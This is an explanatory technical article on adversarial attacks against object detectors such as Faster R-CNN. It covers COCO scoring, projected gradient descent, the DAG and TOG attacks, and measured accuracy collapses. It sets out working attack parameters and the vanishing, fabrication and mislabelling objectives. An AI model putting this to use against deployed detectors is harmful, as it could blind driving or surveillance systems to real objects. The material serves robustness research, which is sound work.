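# Adversarial attacks on object detectors: how projected gradient descent destroys Faster R-CNN's accuracy and how much of the damage transfers to lighter detectors

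## How Faster R-CNN detects objects and how its accuracy is measured

Object detection is the computer vision task of finding every object in an image that belongs to certain classes and marking where it is. An image classifier gives one label to a whole image, while a detector returns a list of objects, each with a rectangular box, a class label such as "person" or "bus", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Small, deliberate changes to an image's pixels can ruin these lists, which self-driving cars, robots and surveillance systems depend on. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness as a serious security risk that researchers have studied far less in detectors than in classifiers.

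Faster R-CNN is among the best-known detectors. Its predecessor R-CNN cut up to 2,000 candidate regions out of an image and ran a neural network on each one. Fast R-CNN saved much of this computation by running the network once over the whole image, but it still needed a separate program to suggest the regions. The usual program, Selective Search, took about two seconds per image. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) replaced it with a small network that reuses features the detector already computes, reducing the time needed to suggest regions to about 10 milliseconds. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists Faster R-CNN as a leading choice where accuracy matters most.

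### One image through the network

Faster R-CNN first passes an image, such as a photograph scaled to 800 by 1,088 pixels, through its backbone, the network that turns the image into features for the rest of the detector. A backbone is usually a stack of convolutions, which are small filters that slide across the image. It outputs a feature map, a grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one patch of the image. Engineers usually start with a backbone already trained to classify images on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures, and adjust it for detection.

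Ren and colleagues used two backbones, now old, with 5 and 13 convolutional layers. PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, now builds the same detector on either ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, or MobileNetV3-Large, a network designed for phones, according to its *faster rcnn* source file. With the MobileNet backbone, the whole detector has 19.4 million parameters and needs about 4.5 billion arithmetic operations per image, according to PyTorch's *torchvision.models.detection.fasterrcnn mobilenet v3 large fpn* page. This version and the "tiny" versions of YOLO, a rival design, are lighter detectors, meaning they have fewer parameters or need less computation.

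The later stages of ResNet-50 produce maps with one cell for every 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels of the image in each direction. The fine maps locate things precisely but hold only simple patterns, while the coarse maps hold features that can separate a dog from a sheep but blur where the animal stands. Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*, introduced a feature pyramid that combines both strengths with little extra computation. It starts from the coarsest map, doubles its size, adds the backbone's own map of that size, and repeats the step down to the finest level. A last convolution smooths each sum. The resulting maps are called P2 to P5, and downsampling P5 gives P6. For the example photograph, P2 is a grid of 200 by 272 cells and P5 a grid of 25 by 34. The pyramid raised accuracy on COCO, the main detection benchmark, by 2.3 points over a strong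 Faster R-CNN without one.

The detection head is everything after the backbone that turns features into boxes, labels and confidence scores. Papers differ on whether the pyramid is part of the backbone. Lin and colleagues build it on top of a backbone, whereas Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues include it in the backbone in *DetectorDetective*, an interactive tool for inspecting attacks on Faster R-CNN. Two experiments that both "keep the backbone fixed" may therefore differ in whether the pyramid is fixed too.

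Next comes the region proposal network (RPN), which suggests boxes likely to contain an object. At every cell of every pyramid map it starts from three reference boxes, or anchors: one wide, one square and one tall. Anchors on P2 have the area of a 32-pixel square, and the size doubles at each level up to a 512-pixel square on P6. The example photograph has about 217,000 anchors in all. For each of them the RPN puts out an objectness score, which estimates the probability that the anchor covers an object of any class, and four numbers that move and stretch the anchor. If the anchor has centre $x_a$ and width $w_a$, the adjusted box has

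$$x = x_a + t_x w_a, \qquad w = w_a e^{t_w},$$

and the same holds for the vertical position and the height. An error of 0.1 in $t_w$ makes the box about 10% too wide.

The objectness scores and the box adjustments both improve accuracy. Ren and colleagues tested this by removing each in turn on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes. With 100 proposals, accuracy was 55.1% when they used those with the best objectness scores and 44.6% when they drew them at random. With 300 proposals, removing the box adjustment, so that raw anchors served as proposals, cut accuracy from 56.8% to 52.1%.

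Neighbouring anchors often produce boxes for the same object, so the detector removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a fixed amount, and repeats the process with the remaining boxes. Ren and colleagues set the overlap limit at 0.7, which left about 2,000 proposals per image, and at test time they usually passed on the best 300. The version that Vellaichamy and colleagues examine allows at most 1,000 proposals.

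The second stage processes each surviving proposal separately. It takes features from P4 for a proposal about 224 pixels across, and from P3 for one half as wide. A pooling step turns the features inside the box into a 7 by 7 grid, whatever the box's shape. Two fully connected layers then produce a score for each class, a score for "background", and new box corrections. The detector drops low-scoring boxes, runs non-maximum suppression again, and outputs the remaining boxes, at most 100 in Vellaichamy and colleagues' version.

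Training pushes all of this in the right direction by lowering a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For the RPN, Ren and colleagues add up two terms:

$$L_{\text{RPN}} = L_{\text{object}} + \lambda L_{\text{box}}.$$

The first term is the average error in the objectness scores, where the correct score is 1 for an anchor that matches a real object and 0 for an anchor on background. An anchor matches an object when their overlap is above 0.7, or when no other anchor overlaps that object more. An anchor counts as background when its overlap with every object is below 0.3, and anchors in between do not count toward the loss. The second term compares the four predicted box numbers with the correct ones, for matching anchors only, and the constant $\lambda$ gives the two terms roughly equal weight. The second stage adds its own class loss and box loss, so Faster R-CNN has four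 losses in total.

### Detectors without a proposal stage

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector because it proposes regions and then classifies them. One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes from the feature maps in a single pass. SSD, RetinaNet and the early versions of YOLO still adjust anchors, while FCOS and newer YOLO versions predict an object's position and size directly. One-stage detectors were originally attractive for their speed, but *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) records that YOLO placed its boxes less accurately than two-stage detectors did, especially on small objects. DETR and its descendant DINO are detection transformers. A transformer relates every part of the feature map to every other part, and DETR uses one to produce a fixed number of predictions, with training that assigns each real object to exactly one of them. DETR needs neither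 anchors nor non-maximum suppression. Winter and colleagues class it as a one-stage detector, which is fair because it skips proposals, but its head is very different from those of the other one-stage detectors. All these families begin with a backbone, often of the same kind. For example, a RetinaNet and a Faster R-CNN can both start from ResNet-50 with the same ImageNet pre-training and differ only in the layers that follow.

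### COCO and its labels

Researchers compare detectors on COCO, short for Common Objects in Context. For *Microsoft COCO* (2014), Lin, Maire and colleagues collected 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes and paid online workers to outline 2.5 million objects in them. An average image has 7.7 labelled objects, compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC. The 2014 paper lists 91 categories, but the detection benchmark uses 80. Most tests, including those in *Weighted boxes fusion* (2019), use the 5,000 images in the 2017 validation set. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) reports that 41% of COCO's objects are "small", meaning that they cover an area of less than 32 × 32 pixels.

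COCO's validation labels miss many objects. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares them with a re-checked set, which has 51.5% more persons, 73.1% more sheep, 123.6% more birds, and 13.8% more vehicles and sports equipment. Much of the difference comes from dense scenes, where COCO allows one "crowd" label for a whole group. A detector can score lower for correctly boxing an unlabelled bird, although the scoring code ignores boxes that fall on a marked crowd. The missing labels limit what a COCO score means in absolute terms, but they probably matter less for attacks, since the clean and altered images are scored against the same labels.

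### From overlap to mean average precision

Scoring a detector requires a way to decide whether a predicted box is correct. The standard measure is overlap, or intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and real boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two identical boxes have an overlap of 1. If a real box is 100 pixels square and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67.

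A copy of COCO's scoring code on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, contains the exact matching rule. For each image and class, the code sorts the detections by confidence and keeps the top 100. In that order, it matches each detection to the unmatched real object it overlaps most, provided the overlap reaches a set threshold. Matched detections are true positives, and the rest are false positives. Each object can be matched only once, so a second box around the same bus counts as a false positive.

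Precision is the share of detections that are true positives. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector has found. Both depend on how many of the ranked detections are counted, so the score is calculated from their values at successive ranks, starting with the most confident detection. Suppose the images contain two real objects of some class and the detector returns three boxes. In descending order of confidence, they are a true positive, a false positive and a true positive.

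| Detections counted | Latest one | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | false | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | true | 2/3 | 2/2 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. In the example, precision is 1 over the first half of the recall range and 2/3 over the second half, so the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. COCO interpolates the curve by taking, at each of 101 evenly spaced recall levels from 0 to 1, the highest precision at that recall or beyond. According to *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018), this is done to smooth out the "wiggles" in the curve. In the example, 51 of the readings are 1 and 50 are 2/3, which average to an AP of 0.835.

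The AP formula in *Weighted boxes fusion* does not match the code. It divides true positives by the sum of true positives, false positives and missed objects. This would give 0.67 here, and it ignores the ranking.

How much an attack lowers AP depends heavily on how the detections are ranked by confidence. If the detector in the example loses its second object, AP falls to about 0.5. If the false alarm moves to the top of the list, AP falls to 0.67. But a hundred more false alarms ranked below the last true box would not lower AP, because the detector has already found every object by that point, so an image covered in low-confidence false boxes can still score well.

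All this is for one class and one overlap threshold. Mean average precision (mAP) averages over the classes, and COCO's main score also averages over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. *Do you get what you see?*, a paper on spotting animals in aerial photographs, writes it as

$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{N_C} \sum_{c} \frac{1}{10} \sum_{t} \text{AP}_{c,t},$$

where $c$ runs over the $N_C$ classes and $t$ over the thresholds. Each of the 80 classes has the same weight, so toasters count for as much as people, however few toasters the images contain.

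AP50 is the same score at the 0.50 threshold alone. It is never lower than the main score and is usually much higher, because the main score also includes stricter thresholds that loosely fitting boxes fail. *Object Detection in 20 Years* reports 59.1% AP50 and 36.2% mAP for a Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid. If every true box in the three-detection example had an overlap of 0.67, it would pass at four of the ten thresholds and fail at the other six, so the AP50 would be 0.83 and the main score 0.33. Comparing an AP50 from one paper with an mAP from another is an easy mistake, and it can make a detector seem far sturdier or weaker than it is.

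A fall in mAP can be reported in percentage points or as a relative drop, which is the fall divided by the clean score. A fall from 40% to 30% is 10 percentage points, or a relative drop of 25%. The MobileNet version of Faster R-CNN has a clean mAP of 32.8% on PyTorch's figures, so the same 10-point fall would be a relative drop of about 30%.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. Winter and colleagues define the attacker's problem as

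$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, \theta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its true labels, $\theta$ the weights of the model and $\delta$ the change to the pixels. Training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$ by adjusting the weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. The usual victim in these experiments is a standard detector, one whose training included only unaltered images.

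The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the most that any pixel value may change. Researchers write it as a fraction of 255, the top of the usual scale for red, green and blue, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 steps in either direction. The limit holds for each value separately, and that leaves an attacker a lot of room. The example photograph has 2.6 million colour values, and an attack may shift all of them at once. (Patch attacks, which paint a conspicuous sticker onto one part of a scene, are a different line of research with different limits.)

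Unlike a classifier, which is either right or wrong, a detector can fail in several ways that affect its score differently. Missing an object lowers recall. Detecting an object that isn't there lowers precision if the detection's confidence is high enough to matter. A wrong label can lower both, because the correct class loses a true positive and the predicted class gains a false positive. A slightly shifted box fails the strictest overlap thresholds first, so it lowers mAP before it affects AP50.

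In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the weights and gradients of the detector being attacked. The gradient shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, and projected gradient descent (PGD) uses it to alter the image in many small steps while keeping the total change within the budget. White-box results estimate the worst damage possible at a given budget, though a stronger attack may exist.

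In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model, the source detector, and tries the altered image on another, the target detector, without using the target's gradients. Winter and colleagues call these models the "surrogate" and the "victim", and they class transfer as a black-box attack, along with attacks that query the target and study its outputs. How hard the test is depends on what the two detectors have in common. An image that PGD has altered against a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 could be tested on the MobileNet version, which keeps the head design but changes the backbone. It could also be tested on a RetinaNet with ResNet-50, which has a different head and the same type of backbone, or on a tiny YOLO, which has almost nothing in common with the source.

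## How projected gradient descent is applied to a detector

Projected gradient descent came to detectors from image classification, and the procedure hardly changed on the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the update rule that most later work uses:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^t} \mathcal{L}(x^t, \theta, y)\right)\right)$$

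Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, and $x$, $\theta$ and $y$ are again the original image, the model's weights and the true labels. The gradient, $\nabla$, holds one number for every colour value in the image: the rate at which the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would rise if that value rose. The sign function keeps only the direction of each number, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far each value moves. The projection, $\Pi$, returns any value that has left the budget $\epsilon$ to the nearest permitted one. Since the budget limits each value separately, projecting just means clipping. (The attack climbs the loss, which makes "descent" a confusing name. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

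For a classifier, $y$ is a single label. For a detector, it is a list of boxes and labels, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that trained the detector. An attack on Faster R-CNN repeats five steps:

1. Run the current image through the backbone, the RPN and the second stage.
2. Compare the outputs with the true boxes and labels, and compute the loss.
3. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient of the loss at every colour value, leaving the weights alone.
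4. Add $\alpha$ to each value with a positive gradient, and subtract $\alpha$ from each value with a negative one.
5. Clip each value so that it stays within $\epsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 255.

Step 4 uses only the sign of each gradient because, for small changes, this raises the loss the most when every colour value has the same limit on how far it can move. If the gradient at value $i$ is $g_i$, a set of small changes $d_i$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i d_i$. When no value may move by more than $\alpha$, that sum is largest if every $d_i$ equals $\alpha \, \text{sign}(g_i)$, and the loss then rises by about $\alpha \sum_i |g_i|$. A photograph has millions of colour values, so even tiny gradients can add up to a large rise.

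The gradient's estimate is accurate only close to the current image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, still moves every pixel value by the whole budget in a single step. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

### One pixel over ten iterations

In *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner*, Lei, Guo and colleagues (2025) attacked a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone on 500 COCO images, using a budget of 16/255, steps of 2/255 and ten iterations. The table shows how one colour value, starting at 100, changes under these settings.

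| Iteration | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient always positive | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| Negative at iteration 4 only | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 | 116 |
| Sign flips every time | 100 | 102 | 100 | 102 | 100 | 102 | 100 | 102 | 100 | 102 | 100 |

If the sign never changes, the value reaches its limit of 116 at the eighth iteration. The ninth step would take it to 118, but clipping returns it to 116. Ten steps of 2 can move the value by up to 20, which is 1.25 times the budget. If one early step goes the other way, the value can still reach the limit at the last iteration, but two such steps would leave it at 112. A value that starts at 250 has less room to increase, because it reaches the top of the colour scale after three steps.

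Mądry and colleagues tested how far PGD can raise the loss of classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR10, two collections of very small images. They started PGD from random points inside the budget, up to 100,000 times for one image. The loss rose steadily and levelled off after a few iterations, and the final values were similar even though the altered images were far apart. From this they conjectured that no other attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD. This is decent evidence for small classifiers, but a detector's loss adds up errors over many objects and several kinds of output, so it may take longer to level off. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), which uses a different iterative attack on YOLOv8, settled on 120 iterations for COCO images.

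### Four losses to choose from

The full training loss of Faster R-CNN is

$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{object}} + \lambda L_{\text{box}} + L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{final box}}.$$

The first two terms belong to the RPN and the last two to the second stage. Ren and colleagues use a log loss for objectness, which is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. For the proposal boxes they use the smooth L1 loss, which Winter and colleagues write as $0.5z^2$ when the error $z$ has $|z|$ below 1 and $|z| - 0.5$ otherwise. The second stage's losses take the same forms.

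An attacker can raise any of the four loss terms, and each does a different kind of harm. Raising the objectness loss on anchors that cover an object pushes the detector to discard them, and raising it on background anchors pushes it to propose empty regions. Raising the proposal box loss moves the proposals, so the second stage reads its features from the wrong part of the image. This loss only counts anchors that match an object, so raising it can't create false alarms directly. Raising the final class loss makes the detector label a bus as a truck or as background. Raising the final box loss makes the predicted box overlap poorly with the object, even when the label is correct.

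An attack on a classifier has one obvious objective because the classifier gives a single answer. Faster R-CNN's loss has four terms, which an attacker can combine in 15 ways before any weighting. The attacker can also choose which objects to attack, or replace the true labels with a false list and lower the loss instead of raising it, which moves the detector's predictions towards that list.

When an image contains many objects, plain PGD on the log loss can keep changing pixels to suppress objects that the detector already misses. The gradient of the loss with respect to the raw score of the correct class is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the detector assigns to that class, and this gradient scales the object's influence on the pixel changes. Its magnitude is only 0.01 for an object still recognised with a probability of 0.99, but 0.99 for an object whose probability has already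 fallen to 0.01.

### Attacks on detectors from 2017 to 2020

One of the earliest gradient attacks on detectors avoids this waste. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which treats every proposal as a small classification problem of its own. For each image, DAG draws a random rule that pairs every class with a wrong one. It then lowers

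$$\sum_n \left[ f_{l_n}(x, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(x, t_n) \right],$$

where $t_n$ is a proposal, $l_n$ its correct class, $l'_n$ the wrong class paired with it, and $f$ the raw score that the detector gives to a class. At each iteration the sum covers only the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly, so a proposal drops out as soon as it is lost.

Attacking proposals is difficult because they change when the image does. Xie and colleagues found that the RPN could propose new regions in the altered image, and that the second stage might classify those correctly. They therefore attacked far more proposals. They raised the overlap limit in non-maximum suppression from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. They then kept only the proposals that overlapped a real object by more than 0.1 and had a confidence above 0.1 for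 that object's class. As a result, almost any box the RPN might propose later was within a few pixels of one already under attack. Using denser proposals made the attack stronger but also slowed it down.

DAG has no fixed budget. Each iteration scales the update so that no colour value moves by more than half a unit on the 255 scale, and the attack stops when every proposal is wrong or after 150 iterations. On two Faster R-CNN models with older backbones, it needed 47 and 41 iterations on average and failed to finish on fewer than 1% of images. The typical change per pixel was less than one unit out of 255. Signed PGD changes an image much more because it moves every value by a full step, even where the gradient is almost zero. The pattern of the change matters more than its size. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations, mAP fell by less than half a point.

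*Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) moved the attack one stage earlier in the network, to the RPN, on the reasoning that a second stage without good proposals has nothing useful to classify. One part of the loss lowers the objectness scores of proposals that cover an object. The other pushes the four box adjustments towards 100,000, an absurdly large value, so that any surviving proposal has the wrong shape. The attack runs for up to 210 iterations and keeps the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of average distortion, above 30 decibels. Changing every colour value by 8 gives almost exactly that ratio, so the limit is roughly comparable to a budget of 8/255, although it lets single values change by more.

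The published settings look unbalanced. With a target of 100,000, the gradient of the squared box term is about 200,000 per unit of adjustment, while the objectness term contributes at most 2.5 per unit of score. Unless the code rescales one of them, the box term must determine nearly all of the update's direction.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), Zhang and Wang described a detector as a model with two tasks, classification and localisation, and grouped eight published attacks by which tasks' losses they used. Five, including DAG, used only a classification loss. The other three, including the attack on the RPN, also used a localisation loss.

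An attack on labels alone can also damage a detector's boxes, which may help explain why it does so much harm. Zhang and Wang tested these cross-effects on SSD, a one-stage detector, using a single attack step with a budget of 8. For candidate boxes near real objects, before non-maximum suppression, they measured how often the labels were right and how well the boxes overlapped the objects. Raising the loss for either classification or localisation also worsened the results for the other. They give two reasons. Both tasks use the same backbone features, so a weakness there affects both. Non-maximum suppression also uses scores and boxes together, so an error in one can remove a good prediction of the other. The first reason fits a result in *Fast R-CNN* (2015), where learning to place boxes improved classification itself by 0.8 to 1.1 points of mAP, which suggests that the tasks draw on common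 features.

Although the two tasks share features, Zhang and Wang found that the gradients of their losses differed in size and often in direction. Adding the losses together can therefore produce a step that lowers one of them. Suppose that at some colour value the classification loss has a gradient of +3 and the localisation loss has one of −5. The sum is −2, and PGD uses only its sign, so the step lowers the colour value, which also lowers the classification loss.

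A year later, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced the TOG (Targeted adversarial Objectness Gradient) family of attacks in *TOG*. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), by the same group, then set out four forms. All four use the PGD update and differ only in the loss, the list of objects the loss compares the output with, and the direction of the step.

| Form | Loss | Compared with | Direction |
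|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | all terms | the real objects | raise |
| Vanishing | objectness | an empty list | lower |
| Fabrication | objectness | an empty list | raise |
| Mislabelling | all terms | the same boxes with wrong labels | lower |

Vanishing and fabrication attacks use the same formula with opposite signs. The objectness loss against an empty list measures how far the detector is from reporting an empty scene. Vanishing lowers this loss to make objects disappear, and fabrication raises it to make the detector report many objects that aren't there. Mislabelling keeps the boxes but changes their labels, for example from "stop sign" to "umbrella". The attacker can choose any wrong class, and the first TOG paper tests both the class the detector ranks second and the one it ranks last.

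Some of these forms need no human labels. The attacker can always use an empty list, and can take the boxes for mislabelling from the detector's own output on the clean image. Zhang and Wang's attacks did require annotations, so they had to leave out one PASCAL VOC test set for which they had none.

Attack names vary between papers, even between the two TOG papers. In the first, Chow and colleagues define fabrication as raising the *full* loss against the detector's own clean predictions. The second paper calls almost the same attack untargeted, but uses real objects instead of predicted ones. Comparing "fabrication" results across papers therefore requires checking the formula first.

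Researchers still test with these attacks, though they are old by the standards of the field. *LipSSD* (2026), which proposes a more robust version of SSD, uses DAG, TOG, and PGD on the classification and localisation losses. *Fluently Lying* (2026) uses PGD with a simpler objective, lowering the sum of the detection confidences over all of a detector's output cells. This is effectively a vanishing attack, though the paper doesn't call it one.

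### Which loss does the most damage

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, compared three objectives under the same PGD settings. The first is the classification loss alone, and the second is the regression loss, meaning the error in the boxes. The third is a class-weighted sum of both,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cwa}} = \sum_i w_i \, \ell_{\text{cls},i} + \sum_i w_i \, \ell_{\text{reg},i},$$

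where $i$ runs over the objects and the weight $w_i$ depends on how many objects of the same class the image contains.

The weighted sum comes from *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021). In a street scene with twenty people and one dog, the people account for most of an unweighted sum, so the detector may still find the dog after the attack. COCO's score weights every class equally, so detecting that dog can add a lot to the score. In the paper's example images, the weighted attack affects the objects in a scene more evenly than attacks on the total loss do.

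The choice of objective barely matters on standard detectors. All three leave a standard Faster R-CNN with an AP50 of 0.2% or less on PASCAL VOC, too close to zero to rank them. Differences appear when Li, Chen and Hu attack detectors hardened by adversarial training. On COCO, with a budget of 4/255, their hardened Faster R-CNN has an AP50 of 25.5% under the classification attack, 29.3% under the weighted sum and 40.5% under the regression attack. For their hardened FCOS, a one-stage detector, the figures are 25.2%, 24.0% and 44.4% in the same order.

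The regression attack is the weakest of the three, probably in part because AP50 counts loosely placed boxes as correct. More surprisingly, the weighted sum does less damage to Faster R-CNN than the classification loss alone, even though it includes that loss. Conflicting gradients like those Zhang and Wang found would explain this, but Li, Chen and Hu don't test that explanation.

Which attack is stronger also varies between studies. On a standard SSD, with the same dataset and budget, Zhang and Wang found the localisation attack slightly stronger than the classification attack (0.0% against 1.5%), while Li, Chen and Hu found it weaker (5.3% against 1.3%). A careful test of a detector should therefore try several attack objectives and report the lowest score.

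### Step size and iteration count

Two attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in strength. One quick way to compare them is to divide the total distance the steps could cover by the budget. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a large benchmark, attacks COCO detectors for up to 20 iterations, with a budget of 8/255 and a step of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares this test with four others.

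| Test | Budget | Step | Iterations | Distance in budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 16/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 1.25 |
| *Fluently Lying* | 2/255 to 8/255 | a quarter of the budget | 10 | 2.5 |
| Chow and colleagues, first TOG paper | about 8/255 | about 2/255 | 10 | 2.6 |
| Li, Chen and Hu, on COCO | 4/255 | 1/255 | 20 | 5 |
| *SemSegBench & DetecBench* | 8/255 | about 2.6/255 | 20 | 6.4 |

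Below 1, the attack can't use its whole budget. Just above 1, it can do so only where the gradient hardly ever changes sign.

Larger steps aren't a good solution, because they restrict the attack to fewer colour values. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that a fixed step limits PGD to a discrete set of values. If the step equals the budget and the attack starts from the clean image, a colour value can only be at the lower limit, the original value or the upper limit. A step of a quarter of the budget allows nine values. A step of a tenth allows 21, but the attack then needs ten steps in the same direction to move a colour value from the original to a limit, and twenty to move it from one limit to the other.

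Li, Chen and Hu tried step sizes of a tenth, a quarter, a half and the whole of the perturbation budget, and a quarter did the most damage. Their 20 iterations were barely enough for the smallest step to correct an early mistake. A quarter is therefore a sensible default, though with 100 iterations a smaller step might well do more damage. They chose PGD over AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks often used to test classifiers, because AutoAttack runs very slowly on detectors and some of its parts only work for classification.

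Weak attack settings overstate the robustness of some detectors more than others. Zhang and Wang found that a standard SSD's accuracy collapsed within a few PGD steps, so even a weak attack shows that it is vulnerable. But a hardened detector, or one whose defence only recognises large changes, can look much more robust under a weak attack than it is. Earlier studies of defences had used FGSM, or PGD with a step equal to the whole perturbation budget, and Li, Chen and Hu showed that at least one defence owed its good results to those settings.

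The number of iterations needed also depends on the model. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* reports that, with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of a quarter of that, PGD fools an undefended ResNet-50 classifier after a median of three iterations, when no colour value has moved by more than 3/255. An attack on a detector has to disrupt the detection of many objects, so three iterations may not be enough. It is better to check that more iterations don't change the result. *Fluently Lying* does this with up to 100 steps and with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. *LipSSD* sets the iteration counts (40 for PGD, 50 for TOG and 100 for DAG) so that each attack reaches its budget on every model.

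Each iteration needs a full forward and backward pass through the detector, so 20 iterations on each of COCO's 5,000 validation images take 100,000 forward and 100,000 backward passes. This may be why some studies use fewer images, such as the 500 used by Lei and colleagues or the first 1,000 used in *Fluently Lying*.

Winter and colleagues found that the budget $\epsilon$ has different meanings in different attack papers. In EBAD, it strictly limits the total change to the image, while in CAA it limits only each step, so the total change can be larger. OSFD produced changes of up to 7 units when its $\epsilon$ was set to 5. Attacks compared at the same $\epsilon$ may therefore alter images by quite different amounts. The simplest way to check is to measure the largest difference between the clean and altered images.

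## How far accuracy falls when the attacker has the model

An attacker who has a standard detector's weights can remove nearly all of its accuracy with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Li, Chen and Hu attacked three detectors on COCO that share a ResNet-50 backbone but have very different heads: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage FCOS, and DN-DETR, a faster-learning version of DETR. Their classification attack cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 40.5% to 0.0%. FCOS fell to 0.5% and DN-DETR to 0.1%.

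Two groups reported similar collapses under other conditions. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) ran PGD against six detectors on 1,000 images from BDD100K, a driving-scene dataset. They used the attacked images to test a method that flags an attack when a detector disagrees with a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked detection transformers, including DINO with Swin-L, a large transformer backbone.

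| Study | Detector | Dataset | Metric | Budget | Iterations | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Chen and Hu | Faster R-CNN | COCO | mAP | 4/255 | 20 | 40.5 | 0.0 |
| | | | AP50 | 4/255 | 20 | 62.2 | 0.1 |
| | FCOS | COCO | mAP | 4/255 | 20 | 41.9 | 0.5 |
| | | | AP50 | 4/255 | 20 | 60.9 | 1.4 |
| | DN-DETR | COCO | mAP | 4/255 | 20 | 41.4 | 0.1 |
| | | | AP50 | 4/255 | 20 | 61.9 | 0.2 |
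| | Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | AP50 | 8/255 | 20 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| | SSD | PASCAL VOC | AP50 | 8/255 | 20 | 76.2 | 1.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | mAP | 16/255 | 40 | 30.2 | 0.18 |
| | RetinaNet | BDD100K | mAP | 16/255 | 40 | 28.7 | 0.01 |
| Jayasundara and colleagues | DETR | COCO | mAP | 8/255 | 10 | 42.1 | 0.97 |
| | DINO, Swin-L | COCO | mAP | 8/255 | 10 | 56.8 | 1.44 |

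The relative drop is at least 97% in every row. Lei and colleagues had found a similar drop in 2025, when PGD reduced their ResNet-50 detector's accuracy from 33.51% to 0.02%. Even on large objects, which detectors normally find most easily, Faster R-CNN's accuracy falls from 52.6% to 0.1% in Li, Chen and Hu's test and from 54.4% to 0.33% in Chen and colleagues' test.

Random noise does very little damage by comparison, as Xie and colleagues also found with shuffled perturbations. When Jayasundara and colleagues added noise with the same 8/255 budget, DETR still scored 39.9% and DINO 56.2%.

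### Smaller budgets and weaker attacks

Chen and colleagues also measured how the accuracy of Faster R-CNN changes with the budget.

| Budget | None | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP (%) | 30.2 | 28.4 | 25.4 | 18.7 | 4.2 | 0.18 |
| Relative drop | | 6% | 16% | 38% | 86% | 99% |

At 4/255 this detector keeps 18.7%, while Li, Chen and Hu's Faster R-CNN, which also has a ResNet-50 backbone, keeps almost nothing. The choice of loss probably doesn't explain the difference, because Chen and colleagues raise the sum of the classification and localisation losses, and a similar sum, weighted by class, brought Li, Chen and Hu's detector down to 0.0%. The driving scenes may be harder to attack, or the step size may be unsuitable. Chen and colleagues don't report a step size, and one that suits a budget of 16/255 could be far too coarse for 4/255. Their figures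 for small budgets are best read as the damage from one particular attack, since a better-tuned one might do much more.

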